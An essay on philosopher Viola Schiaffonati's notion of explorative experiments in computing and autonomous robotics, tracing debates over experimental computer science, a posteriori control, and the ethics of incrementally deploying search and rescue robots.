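# Viola Schiaffonati on explorative experiments in computing and robotics

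## Experiments in computing and exploration in science before 2015

An explorative experiment tests what a new technology can do, and where it fails, in surroundings its designers could not fully model. Viola Schiaffonati, an Italian philosopher of science, named these tests during a long dispute about what "experiment" should mean in computing. She holds that engineers run them all the time, and that they are still experiments, though they differ from controlled tests of a hypothesis.

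According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), Schiaffonati took her degrees in philosophy, at Milan and Genoa, but has belonged to the Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Laboratory of the Politecnico di Milano since 1999. She has therefore spent her career among the people whose tests she writes about. She is now full professor of logic and philosophy of science in the Politecnico's department of electronics, information and bioengineering, according to TU Wien's profile *Viola Schiaffonati*.

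*Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing* (Schiaffonati, 2015) describes a robot that has to drive itself from one place to another. Its designers gave it a routine for avoiding obstacles with straight sides, but it encounters a round one. The robot may choose the wrong way around, choose the right way but carry it out badly, or fail because of a bug in its program. Ordinary software testing deals with the bug, but the other errors depend on how the robot interacts with the room. The designers can hardly know which features of the room their model has left out until the robot is there, so they switch it on and watch. This raises the question of whether they have performed an experiment and, if so, what the hypothesis was.

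### The controlled experiment

Most scientists would understand an experiment as a controlled test of a stated hypothesis, in which the experimenter chooses the factors in advance, varies some and holds the others fixed. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio (2013), in *Computing and Experiments*, trace this idea to the seventeenth century and distinguish it from plain observation. In their example, looking at a drop of water through a microscope is observation, but colouring the drop first with a reagent, so that the microorganisms in it show up, is already an experimental procedure.

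Their model case is Galileo's work on falling bodies. Galileo picked two quantities, the distance a body falls and the time it takes, and looked for a constant relation between them, treating the air as absent. Distance grows with the square of the time, so a body that falls for twice as long falls four times as far. This result depends on the choice of those two quantities and on the assumption that whatever Galileo left out made no difference. Laboratories exist because that assumption is usually false outside them.

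Computing has experiments of this kind too. Schiaffonati describes one that tested the benefits of design patterns, which are proven solutions to recurring problems in software design. In an earlier version of the test, 29 volunteers from a single organisation worked with pen and paper. The researchers who repeated it hired 44 professionals from several companies, gave them a real programming environment, and set out beforehand what they expected to find. Researchers in the field would readily call this an experiment, but they disagree about how much other work in computing counts as one.

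### The dispute over experimental computer science

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, took a very broad view of what counts as an experiment. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they declared that "each new machine that is built is an experiment", and each new program as well. Building a machine raises a question, which its makers answer by running it and measuring what it does. Newell and Simon saw little need for statistics, because people design machines and programs and can inspect how they work. Researchers can find the flaw in a theorem-proving program by running it a few times and looking inside, without building a hundred copies.

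Looking inside the machine works as long as the problem lies there. Newell and Simon remarked that designers can foresee every variation in the environment only while the task is narrow, and that this changes once computers become agents that must handle "the full contingencies of the natural world". They were writing about intelligence rather than testing, but the robot in front of the round obstacle is in the same position, and its makers can't learn what rooms it will meet by looking inside it.

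In 1979 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society, published a report by Feldman and Sutherland that called for the "rejuvenation" of experimental computer science. It started an argument that lasted decades, partly because Feldman and Sutherland never defined "experimental", as the historian of computing Matti Tedre complains in his section of *The Role and Relevance of Experimentation in Informatics*, a workshop report by Andujar, Schiaffonati and colleagues. The word could mean exploratory work on untested techniques or the use of experiments to test hypotheses, and people from the mathematical, engineering and scientific branches of computing each understood it in the sense they were used to.

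The computer scientist Peter Denning wanted experiments in computing only to test hypotheses. In a short 1980 article, which Schiaffonati quotes, he asked colleagues always to have "a clear plan for testing a clear hypothesis" and to stop calling hacking science. Building a system to "see what happens" did not qualify, and he warned that other scientists would stop taking computer scientists seriously if they carried on that way. In 1998 Walter Tichy was still pleading for more experiments, without which he thought computer science might dry up and become an auxiliary discipline. But Tichy wrote that experiments also reveal new phenomena from which people can then form theories, a role that is hard to reconcile with Denning's rule that the hypothesis must come first.

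Others doubted that computing needed experiments at all. John McCarthy hoped in 1962 that computer-checked proofs would one day replace debugging, and Juris Hartmanis held in 1994 that demonstrations can take the place of experiments. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio answer that such a proof shows that a program meets its specification. It does not show whether the specification captures what people wanted, or how the physical computer and the world around it will behave. This gap may be small for a program that sorts a list, but it is most of the problem for a robot.

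Calls for better experiments in computing had uneven results. Schiaffonati looked at the 50 most cited papers of 2003–2012 in the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* and found some form of controlled experiment in more than a fifth of them. For autonomous mobile robots, which find their way without a human driver, she relies on surveys by Francesco Amigoni, a roboticist and her frequent co-author, and colleagues. One survey covered ten years of papers at a leading conference on autonomous agents, and none of the experiments in those papers qualified as controlled. Few researchers tested their systems in several different environments, few reported anomalies, and the statistical analysis was limited.

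Denning would read these figures as a sign that robotics is immature and should catch up. Schiaffonati grants some immaturity but thinks the main reason for them is that experimenters cannot control robots and their surroundings in the way they can control a study of programmers at their desks. A survey of published papers cannot settle this, since the literature would have the same gaps whether researchers were lazy or the subject was intractable. Her case therefore depends on the argument about what experimenters can control.

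Tedre collected the ways computer scientists use the word "experiment" and found five common ones. He did not prescribe how the word should be used. The robot examples in the table illustrate these five uses.

| Use of "experiment" | What nobody knows yet | With a robot that must cross a room |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Whether the thing can be done at all | The builders show that the robot reaches the far side |
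| Trial | How well the system meets set requirements | They time twenty crossings in the laboratory and count collisions |
| Field | How well it does where people will use it | They take the same measurements in a hospital corridor during visiting hours |
| Comparison | Whether it beats the alternatives | They send two navigation programs through the same course |
| Controlled | Whether one factor affects another | They fix the light, the floor and the speed, vary only the shape of the obstacle, and test the hypothesis that round ones cause more collisions |

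Trial, field and comparison experiments all need a measure chosen in advance. A controlled experiment also needs a hypothesis, while a feasibility demonstration needs to show little more than whether something works. The last row of the table shows that engineers can run a controlled experiment on obstacle shape once they suspect that shape matters. The earlier stage, when they have no such suspicion and are trying to find out what to measure, is harder to classify. Schiaffonati eventually proposed a sixth category for it, drawing on the work of historians of physics and biology.

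### Exploration in the natural sciences

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science in the English-speaking world treated experiments mainly as tests of theories. Ian Hacking's book *Representing and Intervening* (1983), which claims that experimentation has a life of its own, is usually cited as the turning point. In Hacking's account, experimenters not only check predictions but also create phenomena and make them stable. His examples include the Hall effect, a voltage that appears across a conductor in a magnetic field, which on his view did not exist until somebody built the apparatus to produce it. *We have never been 'new experimentalists'*, a history of this turn, disputes that there was ever a single movement behind it. The philosophers, sociologists and historians who took up experiments in the 1980s agreed on little beyond the idea that experimenters intervene in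 the world. Hacking's claim gave people a reason to study experiments that were not directed by a theory, but it did not explain how such experiments proceed.

That account came in the following decade, when, as Beauchemin and Staley note, Friedrich Steinle, Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent independently introduced the term "exploratory experimentation". In *Entering New Fields*, Steinle (1997) applies the term to experiments that are not driven by a specific theory, typically when researchers have no theory or even lack the concepts to state one. His main case is the early study of electromagnetism.

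In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire connected to a battery deflects a nearby magnetic needle. Researchers across Europe easily repeated the effect but found that they could not describe it. Steinle explains in the *Introduction* (2016) to his book on the episode that physicists thought in terms of attraction and repulsion, and the needle seemed to do neither. Early reports resorted to compass directions. Although the apparatus was only a battery, a wire and a needle, describing its arrangement often took half a page, and each description applied only to that arrangement.

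André-Marie Ampère, a mathematician in Paris with no experience of experimenting, started work that September. He varied the positions of wire and needle and looked for a rule that would cover all the cases. Within days he had one, based on two concepts that nobody had had a month earlier, "left of the current" and "right of the current". For an imagined swimmer in the wire, moving with the current and facing the needle, one pole always turns to the left and the other to the right. *Scientific Promise* (2026) stresses that Ampère started without a hypothesis to confirm or reject.

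The picture of the swimmer soon led him to suspect that electric currents inside the Earth cause its magnetism, and then that currents cause all magnetism. He spent a good deal of money on apparatus to test the idea, and showed that two current-carrying spirals attract each other when the currents run the same way and repel each other when they run opposite ways. He then stopped exploring positions and looked for a mathematical law of force. He had moved from exploring to testing in about three weeks.

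Steinle's deeper point is that a researcher can test a hypothesis only after stating it, and can state it only in concepts that already work. When an unexpected effect has shaken those concepts, researchers cannot state a clear hypothesis first. This is a better reply to Denning than any that came out of computing, although Steinle was not thinking of computers. The argument has a limit, because careful exploration can lead researchers to different working concepts. Michael Faraday in London explored the same effect a year after Ampère and arrived at the beginnings of his lines of force, which clashed with Ampère's forces acting at a distance. Physicists were still arguing about the two frameworks decades later.

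Steinle's *Introduction* describes a broad range of experimental work, between theory testing and "mindless fumbling about with an apparatus", that philosophers have barely studied. He wrote in 1997 that exploratory work "may well be highly systematic and driven by typical guidelines", a passage quoted in *The Culture of Exploratory Experimentation at CERN and the Future Colliders* (2019). The chief guideline is to vary many conditions one after another, note which of them matter, and look for regularities of the form "if this, then that". According to *Scientific Promise*, Kevin Elliott later classified exploratory experiments by what the experimenters aim for, what role theory plays, and how they vary the parameters.

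Theory does play a part in exploratory experiments. In 1997 Burian wrote about the Belgian biologist Jean Brachet, who between 1938 and 1952 used histochemical techniques, which show by chemical reactions where substances sit in a tissue, in work that bore on how cells make proteins. Burian saw this as a style of inquiry that theory did not guide. But a biologist who stains cells relies on a fair amount of chemistry, just as Ampère relied on what people knew about batteries and magnets. Schiaffonati quotes a 2007 definition by C. Kenneth Waters, in which exploratory experimenters aim at significant findings about some phenomena without using a theory of those phenomena to narrow down in advance what they might find. They may still use any amount of theory to build their instruments or to read the results.

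In 2007 Burian added an argument more relevant to robotics than the example of Ampère's swimmer. He argued that some systems are too complicated to investigate by starting from a theory. Steinle's kind of exploration takes place early in a field and ends once the concepts have settled, but Burian's reason for exploring can still apply after that. Roboticists already have the concepts of an obstacle and a wheel, but they have no way to work out what thousands of possible combinations of wheels, sensors, programs, furniture and people will do. Schiaffonati adopts the appeal to complexity but sets aside the dispute about theory, because she thinks it is unclear what a theory in computer engineering would be. She marks the difference by writing "explorative" where the historians write "exploratory".

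### Artefacts, aims and control

The analogy with Ampère fails in one respect, because he wanted to know how nature works and the people testing the robot want it to get across the room. Schiaffonati's section of the report by Andujar and colleagues starts from the notion of a technical artefact, an object designed to fulfil a function. A full description of such an object must explain what it is for, what it consists of and how to use it. An aeroplane can therefore be good or bad as an aeroplane, whereas an electron cannot be good or bad as an electron, although a theory about electrons can be good or bad. Unlike a test of nature, a test of an artefact always includes a judgement of how good the object is.

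Schiaffonati summarises a related distinction between epistemic and directly action-guiding experiments, which the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson drew in work dated 2015. An epistemic experiment is meant to show how the natural world works. A directly action-guiding experiment has to meet two criteria. The outcome sought must be the achievement of a goal that people desire, and the intervention tested must be one that people might use outside an experiment to reach that goal. In Hansson's example, a clinical trial of a painkiller, the outcome is less pain, which patients want anyway, and the intervention is a treatment that doctors might later prescribe. Galileo's experiment meets neither criterion, because getting the body to the ground was not a practical goal and dropping it was not a possible method for achieving one.

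A painkiller trial can be controlled as strictly as one likes, with random assignment and a placebo for comparison. Hansson's distinction concerns an experiment's purpose and does not by itself excuse anyone from stating a hypothesis. Most tests of robots are directly action-guiding, but Denning could accept that and still ask for a clear plan.

Schiaffonati draws on Peter Kroes, a Dutch philosopher of technology, to show why the plan may be unavailable. Also in 2015, Kroes examined the traditional idea of experimental control and, by Schiaffonati's account, found that it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the experimenter is not part of the system under study. The second is that the experimenter controls the independent variables and the set-up, and so can change one thing, observe what follows, and rearrange the apparatus if necessary. Both assumptions held in Galileo's experiments,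 so he did not have to consider them.

New technologies often satisfy neither, because they work only within a socio-technical system of technical artefacts, people and institutions. World civil aviation, with its aircraft, pilots, airlines and rules, is a standard example. Nobody can set the variables from outside such a system, since whoever introduces a new device is also a participant. Passengers and regulators respond both to a change and to the news that it is a trial. The boundary between the system and its environment is not obvious either.

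Schiaffonati acknowledges that a robot in a laboratory differs from civil aviation, but she claims that tests of autonomous robots already share some of these features. In search and rescue, where robots look for victims after a disaster, human operators supervise the machines and step in when something unexpected happens. The operators need training for this, and their decisions are part of the performance being tested. The people who run the test have usually built the robot too, so they lack the distance that Kroes's first assumption requires. Outside evaluators could restore some of that distance, but they could do less about the second assumption, because nobody can control a factor in advance if nobody has thought of it. Schiaffonati therefore moves part of the control to after the robot is in place.

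## The definition of explorative experiments, 2015–2016

Schiaffonati published her definition in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*, online in May 2015 and in print in 2016. The paper is mostly about robots but ends with a discussion of society because it was part of a special issue on new technologies as social experiments. She starts from a loose description, the investigation of new ideas or techniques "without the typical constraints of rigorous experimental methodologies", which would cover almost any tinkering. She then works towards a narrower definition, in which explorative experiments are a special kind of directly action-guiding experiment, in Hansson's sense of trying out an action that could later serve the same practical goal. Her example is a systematic test of a robot that helps an elderly woman at home. The outcome sought is that the robot and the woman interact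 properly, and the intervention is the careful tuning of the robot's abilities.

She adds three features to this. First, explorative experiments test artefacts, which people have built to fulfil a function. Second, they investigate "the realm of possibilities" for how the artefact works and interacts with its environment when no proper theory is available, rather than testing hypotheses. Third, the experimenters cannot control all the factors from the beginning, so they exercise part of their control after putting the artefact into its environment. Schiaffonati calls this a posteriori control, as opposed to a priori control, in which the experimenter chooses and fixes the factors before the experiment begins.

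The words "in part" allow for the experimenters having some control from the start. In Schiaffonati's introduction, the later control begins once the artefact is in "society". The final definition uses "environment" instead, which also fits a robot that has never left the laboratory. She concedes that her experiments are social only in a very weak sense, where society means only the people who use the technology.

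Schiaffonati chose the spelling "explorative" to stay out of the philosophers' dispute about theory, yet her own definition includes the absence of a theory. The two positions are consistent if "theory" means anything that would let designers predict the outcome. She does say that investigators lack enough information for exact expectations, because they have either no theory or no previous experience. On that reading, a test stops being explorative once engineers have observed enough similar robots in similar rooms, even if nobody writes down a theory.

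### Programmers and robots compared

As evidence that computing needs this category, Schiaffonati contrasts software engineering with mobile robotics. More than a fifth of the 50 software engineering papers she examined used controlled experiments, while Amigoni's survey of mobile robotics conference papers found none.

Schiaffonati and Verdicchio (2015), in *Rethinking Experiments in a Socio-Technical Perspective*, break down the software figure. Eleven of the 50 papers reported controlled experiments, seven with human subjects and four without. The others were 12 case studies, 11 reviews, 11 empirical analyses, three comparative analyses and two field studies. The count of 11 controlled experiments may be slightly high. One of the seven with human subjects presented a model for predicting software defects, with variables taken from questionnaires sent to managers involved in 31 projects.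 The work is useful, but it is hard to see from the description which factor anyone varied while holding the others fixed. Excluding it would reduce the share of controlled experiments to exactly a fifth of the 50 papers.

Human subjects also made the software experiments less controlled than the label suggests. In a study of diagrams that show how a program is organised, 38 students in Spain worked in their own language, but 23 students in Italy received the material in English, and some needed extra time to ask what it meant. In another study, 81 students modelled two systems that always appeared in the same order, so tiredness may have affected their work on the second. The experimenters could have avoided both problems by translating the material and varying the order of the tasks. The pressures of a company would have been harder to reproduce. In the study of design patterns described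 earlier, several of the 44 professionals abandoned a solution that did not work, which programmers in industry cannot do.

Still, these researchers could name what had disturbed their results, and this difference is Schiaffonati's strongest support. The percentages are weaker evidence, because one would expect to find controlled experiments in a journal devoted to empirical methods, and its most cited papers are not a fair comparison for a decade of conference papers on robots. Robotics was also becoming stricter, as researchers increasingly ran competing systems on the same public data and reused the code from earlier experiments. A reader who thought the field was merely young could cite this as evidence.

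### What can go wrong on the way from A to B

The argument depends on the example of a robot that has to drive from A to B and meets a round obstacle its designers had not planned for. Schiaffonati lists several ways this could go wrong, including a bug in the program, a wrong decision about the obstacle, bad movement around it, and a failure to carry out a correct decision, for instance because the wheels slip.

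A tester can catch the bug without switching on a robot, by feeding the program invented sensor readings and checking its output. The other errors are harder to find this way, because a program can meet its specification and still steer the robot badly. Suppose the avoidance routine looks for a flat side, follows it and turns at the corner. A barrel has no flat side or corner, so the routine has nothing to follow, even though the code has no bugs.

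One could object that anybody might have guessed the robot would meet a barrel, and that a tester who thinks of barrels can add them to a simulation. The slipping wheels are a better example. Schiaffonati holds that it is "almost impossible" to predict, before the robot is in its real environment, which features of that environment its designers have represented badly. This is plausible for features nobody has considered, but much less so for round objects, about which a designer could easily state a hypothesis.

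She then identifies three forms of control that the experimenters still have. They set the questions and the directions in which to explore. They organise the robot's behaviour for the particular experiment, and can reconsider it after seeing the wheels slip. Finally, they measure performance, analyse and explain the data, and generalise from them, which she regards as weaker forms of control. But the distinctive part is the revision that follows a failure. The experimenters choose their questions and the robot's initial behaviour before it moves, which is a priori control. Measurement and analysis come afterwards, but astronomers also do both without controlling what they observe.

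### Control, or observation and repair?

Schiaffonati developed the idea partly in response to Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft. Van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) describes introducing any new technology into society as a de facto social experiment, because unexpected consequences are likely even after every reasonable effort to foresee them. Society can make the experiment deliberate by introducing the technology gradually and learning from what happens.

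According to Schiaffonati, van de Poel sets two conditions for an experiment: the phenomenon under study must result from an intervention, and learning must be one of the aims. An experiment can meet both conditions without the experimenter controlling it. Schiaffonati accepts the conditions but thinks control separates experimenting from other ways of investigating. If control is not required, she fears, social experiments could be going on all the time "whether we are aware of them or not".

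She supports this with a passage from Radder (2009), in *The philosophy of scientific experimentation*. Radder writes that not every intervention in the material world counts as a scientific experiment, and that successful experiments need some stability and reproducibility, which presuppose "a measure of control" of the system and its environment. The passage helps her case but doesn't settle the dispute, because it sets a requirement for *successful* experiments. Van de Poel could reply that an uncontrolled experiment is still an experiment, though people learn less from it.

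Radder gives a more useful account of what control consists of. Experimenters have to know how their apparatus may interact with its surroundings, and to sort those interactions into necessary, allowed and forbidden ones. Ampère, for example, expected the Earth's magnetism to disturb his needle, and designed his experiment so that it did no harm. The robot's builders can't make a complete list of interactions for a building they can't model, but they can add to the list. Once the wheels have slipped, they can add the floor surface and, on the next run, keep it the same or vary it on purpose. A posteriori control would then mean controlling the next run by using what the builders learned from the last one. Schiaffonati does not put it this way, but I doubt that a looser reading can justify the word "control".

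A gardener whose robot mower keeps getting stuck under a hedge, and who puts a board in front of the hedge, has also observed and adjusted, but does not need to find out whether the board made the difference. Engineers who fit rougher tyres and then see their robot reach B have likewise only repaired it, and their successful run involved a different machine from the failed one. To control one factor in the ordinary sense, they would have to run the robot several times on the same floor with the old tyres and with the new ones. Schiaffonati does not require this comparison. She describes her notion of a posteriori control as very preliminary and expects it to take different forms in different fields.

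Mikhalevich (2025), in *Intervention and experiment*, gives Schiaffonati some support by arguing that control is what distinguishes an experiment, and that researchers can sometimes achieve it afterwards, through analysis. One example is John Snow, who traced cholera in nineteenth-century London to contaminated water by comparing households with different water supplies. Snow did not assign the supplies, but the comparison worked because a household's source of water did not depend on things like social class, so chance had already separated the groups. If this counts as control, then analysis after the event can provide it. But Snow had many households to compare, and a robot that crosses one corridor a few times provides nothing similar. Mikhalevich also drops the requirement of intervention, which Schiaffonati and van de Poel both keep.

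### Eleven prize-winning papers

The obstacle example shows how an explorative experiment might go. To find out whether roboticists perform such experiments, Amigoni and Schiaffonati, in *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics*, examined 11 papers that had won awards for cognitive robotics between 2010 and 2015 at ICRA and IROS, two of the largest robotics conferences. They found many feasibility, trial, field and comparison experiments, but hardly any that fully qualified as controlled experiments. They also found tests with an explorative character, which they sorted by purpose.

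| Purpose | What the designers want to know | Example from the prize-winning papers |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the role of parameters | Which settings suit the robot to its environment | The builders of a robot that improvises jazz with a person measured how loud its strikers sounded when they switched on the electromagnets for different lengths of time |
| Confirming expectations or hypotheses | Whether the robot behaves as they expected | A team working on a robot that learns adjectives for how things feel found support for the hypothesis that it could describe completely new objects |
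| Getting insights into behaviour | How a component or condition affects what the robot does | The designers of an outdoor robot noticed that complex commands helped it find the right goal, because they were less ambiguous than simple ones |
| Assessing generality | Whether the robot copes with conditions outside its design | Researchers tested a robot that handles soft food on tofu, which they had left out of its training |

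The tofu test is most like the round obstacle case, since in both the robot faces something its design did not cover. But the researchers deliberately left tofu out of the design. They knew which condition they were changing, so they had more a priori control than the definition suggests.

Amigoni and Schiaffonati call their sample significant but do not claim that it is exhaustive. It is small, it comes from a single branch of robotics, and prize-winning papers are unlikely to be typical. They did the sorting themselves, illustrated it with excerpts, and admit that the boundaries between the purposes are fuzzy. The explorative excerpts come from 10 of the 11 papers, which suggests that the practice is widespread, while the examples of confirmation come from only two. But they give no counts, and the excerpts alone are not enough to determine how common any of the purposes is.

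A footnote points to a more serious difficulty. Most of the 11 papers describe only the final, successful tests in detail and give only hints of the cycle of testing and redesign. That cycle is central to what Amigoni and Schiaffonati mean by exploration. Laboratory notebooks, or a few months spent watching a robotics group at work, would have been better evidence than published papers. Amigoni and Schiaffonati also acknowledge that explorative experiments are hard to repeat and that this could lead to over-optimistic readings of the results, but they leave this problem for later. The problem is worse if failed runs go unpublished. Radder's advice to specify exactly what should be reproducible would help. For example, another laboratory could check how often a robot gets past a barrel, even though it may never reproduce the robot's path around it.

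### The revised definition

At the end of the survey Amigoni and Schiaffonati offer a new definition with four features. The testing of artefacts and the partly a posteriori control remain. The other two features are new:

- The experimenters aim to refine the intervention step by step, where "intervention" covers both knowledge and action. Their ultimate purpose is to probe its possibilities and limits, and not to test a general theory.
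- Designers and experimenters need not be different people, and practitioners often become experimenters.

The overlap between designers and experimenters, which appeared in 2015 as a reason why traditional control fails, later became part of the definition of an explorative experiment. This describes robotics laboratories accurately, but it also makes a known source of bias a defining feature.

The change from "hypothesis" to "general theory" matters more. Under the 2015 definition, explorative experiments do not test hypotheses, so a test that confirms one could not be explorative. This would exclude one of the four purposes in the survey. Under the new wording, designers may test whether a robot behaves as they expect in a certain setting, as long as they are not testing a general theory. The authors made the same adjustment to Schiaffonati's 2015 statement that experimenters cannot express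 what they explore as clear hypotheses. In the survey, these are clear hypotheses "derived from a strong theory".

This removes the contradiction but blurs the line between explorative and controlled experiments. Schiaffonati's model of a controlled experiment is the one in which programmers tested design patterns, and they were not testing a general theory either. An explorative experiment could now even satisfy Denning, who asked only for a clear plan to test a clear hypothesis. The distinction depends almost entirely on the timing of control, which is the part of the definition that most needs further work. When Schiaffonati later summarised the idea in *Experimenting with computing and in computing*, she returned to the original wording, in which hypotheses "cannot be clearly stated".

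The two papers also differ on where explorative experiments belong among Tedre's five kinds. In 2015 Schiaffonati introduced them as a further category, which would make them a sixth kind. In a footnote to the survey, Amigoni and Schiaffonati call them "an orthogonal dimension", so that a feasibility test or a comparison could be explorative as well. The excerpts they quote fit the footnote better, because two of them seem to come from one experiment. One of the prize-winning teams compared two ways of starting a program that picks out objects in a scene. Amigoni and Schiaffonati quote the team's verdict on which did better as an example of a comparison experiment, and quote its remarks on why the other did slightly worse, from the same page, as an example of gaining insight.

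If exploration were an orthogonal dimension, a controlled experiment could be explorative too. But the definition requires experimenters to exercise part of their control afterwards, so an experiment with every factor fixed in advance can never be explorative, even when its purpose is to find out what a robot can do. Amigoni and Schiaffonati could drop that requirement and define exploration by its purpose alone, or keep it and accept that the dimension covers only four of the five kinds of experiment. They leave the exact position of explorative experiments open.

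## From method to the ethics of testing robots, 2018–2022

When engineers cannot fully learn how a robot behaves until they put it among people, those people bear some of the risk. The idea of a posteriori control therefore raises ethical questions. *Editors’ Overview*, the introduction to the special issue that contained Schiaffonati's 2015 definition, moves directly from her idea to the question of when a social experiment is justified.

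Schiaffonati took up that question with Amigoni in a 2018 article for roboticists, and then twice on her own. *Explorative Experiments and Digital Humanism* (2021) argued that researchers should reconsider the moral principles of natural-science experiments when they experiment with digital technologies, because the risks are so uncertain. *Explorative Experiments* (2022) developed the argument at greater length for search and rescue robots.

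The basic argument is that designers cannot foresee how an autonomous robot will behave in the field, so anticipating its effects is not enough. Waiting until they know the effects would halt development. They should therefore introduce the robot in small steps, watch what happens, and improve it before the next step.

### The case for small steps

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little operating experience with it to judge its social benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was experimental in this sense, whereas a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. Engineers have more than fifty years' experience of nuclear power, but that is very little for judging how to store waste that must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years. Amigoni and Schiaffonati applied the term mainly to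 autonomous robots in unstructured surroundings, since factory robots work in places arranged for them.

The uncertainty about such robots is severe in Schiaffonati's sense, meaning that it is hard to express even as probabilities. Someone rolling a die knows the odds, but a robot's designers may not even have a list of possible outcomes. Machine learning makes this worse. In the older approach to AI, a designer wrote an explicit model of the problem, ran a program that reasoned with it, and corrected the model if the answer was poor. With machine learning, the designer chooses a family of models, such as neural networks, and a program builds the model from data. If that model fails, the designer has much less idea what to correct.

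Schiaffonati gives the example of researchers who wanted robots to recognise places. They found that neural networks trained to categorise scenes did better than networks trained to recognise objects, and they could not have predicted this without running the experiment. This shows that they needed an experiment, but not that the experiment had to be exploratory, because researchers can plan and control a comparison of two kinds of network on the same task in advance. The gap between the laboratory and the field is a better reason for exploration, because robots learn from data collected in tidy places and then have to work in untidy ones. Simulation helps, especially with flying robots that cannot survive many collisions, but engineers often don't know why a simulated result does or doesn't carry over to the real world.

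Van de Poel starts from the control dilemma, which David Collingridge formulated in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its social effects will be. If they wait until they know the effects, the technology may be so entrenched that changing it is very hard.

One response is to try harder to foresee the effects. Schiaffonati cites the ethical design guidelines from the engineers' association IEEE as one such attempt, and considers it useful but insufficient. Van de Poel adds that anticipation can draw attention away from more ordinary problems and toward thrilling but improbable scenarios, such as tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed the planet.

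The other response is precaution, which Schiaffonati quickly dismisses, arguing that it would stop any development whose impact is uncertain. Only the strictest version would do that. A moderate version could allow small, reversible trials, and would then be hard to distinguish from the policy she recommends.

That policy of small, monitored steps is called incrementalism. Van de Poel traces it to Karl Popper, who preferred piecemeal social reform to revolution, and to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that planners with limited knowledge have to "muddle through". In *Explorative Experiments and Digital Humanism*, Schiaffonati holds that uncertainty about how a system behaves can be "translated" into incrementalism as an ethical policy. But that uncertainty could equally justify keeping a robot in the laboratory. To justify taking it out slowly, she must also judge that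 the likely benefits are worth some risk to people.

Introducing robots in small steps also works only if the harm shows up while the steps are still small. A robot's tendency to bump into people will show up in the first building where it is used. But if rescue services dismissed their human search teams because robots were cheaper, the damage might appear only years later, in a disaster the robots could not handle.

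### Searching a building after a gas leak

Schiaffonati illustrates the problem with a team of robots that must map a building after a gas leak and report where the victims are. The robots can either move very slowly with long-range sensors and a wide communication range, or move faster with short-range sensors and a limited communication range. She says nobody can choose the better configuration before sending the robots in, because no framework exists for predicting their performance.

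An invented example shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose a slow robot drives at half a metre a second and sees 20 metres in every direction, while a fast one drives at one metre a second and sees 5 metres. The floor measures 80 metres by 40. If it is an open hall, the slow robot can see all of it on a single drive down the middle, while the fast robot has to make four parallel passes, with a short drive between passes. If the floor is divided into small offices, the walls block both sensors equally, and both robots have to follow the same 300-metre route past every room.

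| Floor plan (all numbers invented) | Slow robot, sees 20 m | Fast robot, sees 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Open hall | 80 m in 2 min 40 s | 350 m in 5 min 50 s |
| Small offices | 300 m in 10 min | 300 m in 5 min |

The slow robot is better in the hall and the fast one is better in the offices. If the rescuers knew the probability *p* that the building was an open hall, they could compare the robots' average times, which in seconds would be 160*p* + 600(1 − *p*) for the slow robot and 350*p* + 300(1 − *p*) for the fast one. The slow robot would be better once *p* exceeded about 0.61. Under severe uncertainty, the rescuers have no reliable value for *p*.

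The example has the same weakness as the round obstacle, though, because rescuers know they are missing the floor plan. They could ask the owner for it, estimate *p* from similar buildings, or send some robots of each kind. Schiaffonati is more worried about "unknown unknowns", features of a disaster that nobody thought to include in the calculation, such as a collapsed ceiling that blocks the radio signal in half the rooms. She mentions early research on predicting how a robot will perform in a new setting. If that research succeeds, it should help with missing floor plans sooner than with problems nobody foresaw.

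The rescuers also cannot settle the matter by trying both configurations during the emergency, because the comparison would delay the victims' rescue by minutes. Most of the exploring must happen beforehand, in mock disasters. But a mock disaster contains only the hazards its organisers thought of, so at some point the robots must go into a real one, with real victims.

### Sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment

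Schiaffonati takes the ethical rules for that step from van de Poel, who compared three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code and the Helsinki Declaration, and adapted their requirements to new technologies. He did not rely on informed consent alone, because it may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, and requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. The information a rational person would want before agreeing to an experimental technology may also not exist.

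His framework has 16 conditions, based on four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. Schiaffonati treats the last two principles together, which gives three groups:

- Seven conditions concern avoiding harm. Experimenters should use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks and benefits first (1), monitor the experiment while protecting privacy (2), be able and willing to change or stop it (3), contain the risks as far as they reasonably can (4), scale up deliberately (5), stay flexible enough to switch technologies (6), and avoid undermining resilience (7).
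- Two concern doing good. It must be reasonable to expect social benefits (8), and everyone must know who is responsible for each part of the experiment, from setting it up to stopping it (9).
- Seven concern autonomy and justice. Subjects should receive information (10), a body with democratic legitimacy should approve the experiment (11), and subjects should be able to influence it (12) and withdraw from it (13). Vulnerable people should stay out of it, receive extra protection or particularly benefit (14). The hazards and benefits should fall fairly (15), and any harm should be reversible or, failing that, earn compensation (16).

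Each of van de Poel's conditions holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and experience may lead people to revise it. He does not intend the conditions as a checklist.

Schiaffonati changes the meaning of two conditions when she applies them to rescue robots. For van de Poel, resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected risks, and it complements the containment of known ones. Schiaffonati instead applies the term to individuals, observing that a trained operator can cope with more than an injured victim can. This is true, but it leaves out whether a rescue service could still manage if its robots failed.

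Schiaffonati's other change is to the condition on responsibility, where she asks for a sharp distinction between scientifically trained experimenters and their subjects. Van de Poel included the condition because social experiments have no clearly identifiable trained experimenter, so engineers, companies and governments have to agree on who does what. His version suits a rescue better, since the fire officer who sends the robot in may have had no part in designing the trial.

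### People who cannot refuse

The condition on scaling up is the easiest to apply. Schiaffonati suggests starting in small buildings without victims, then moving to larger areas with victims in different conditions. However, rescue services cannot choose the order in which disasters happen. The first real call after the mock trials may be to a collapsed hospital, and the service would need to have decided in advance whether to leave the robots behind.

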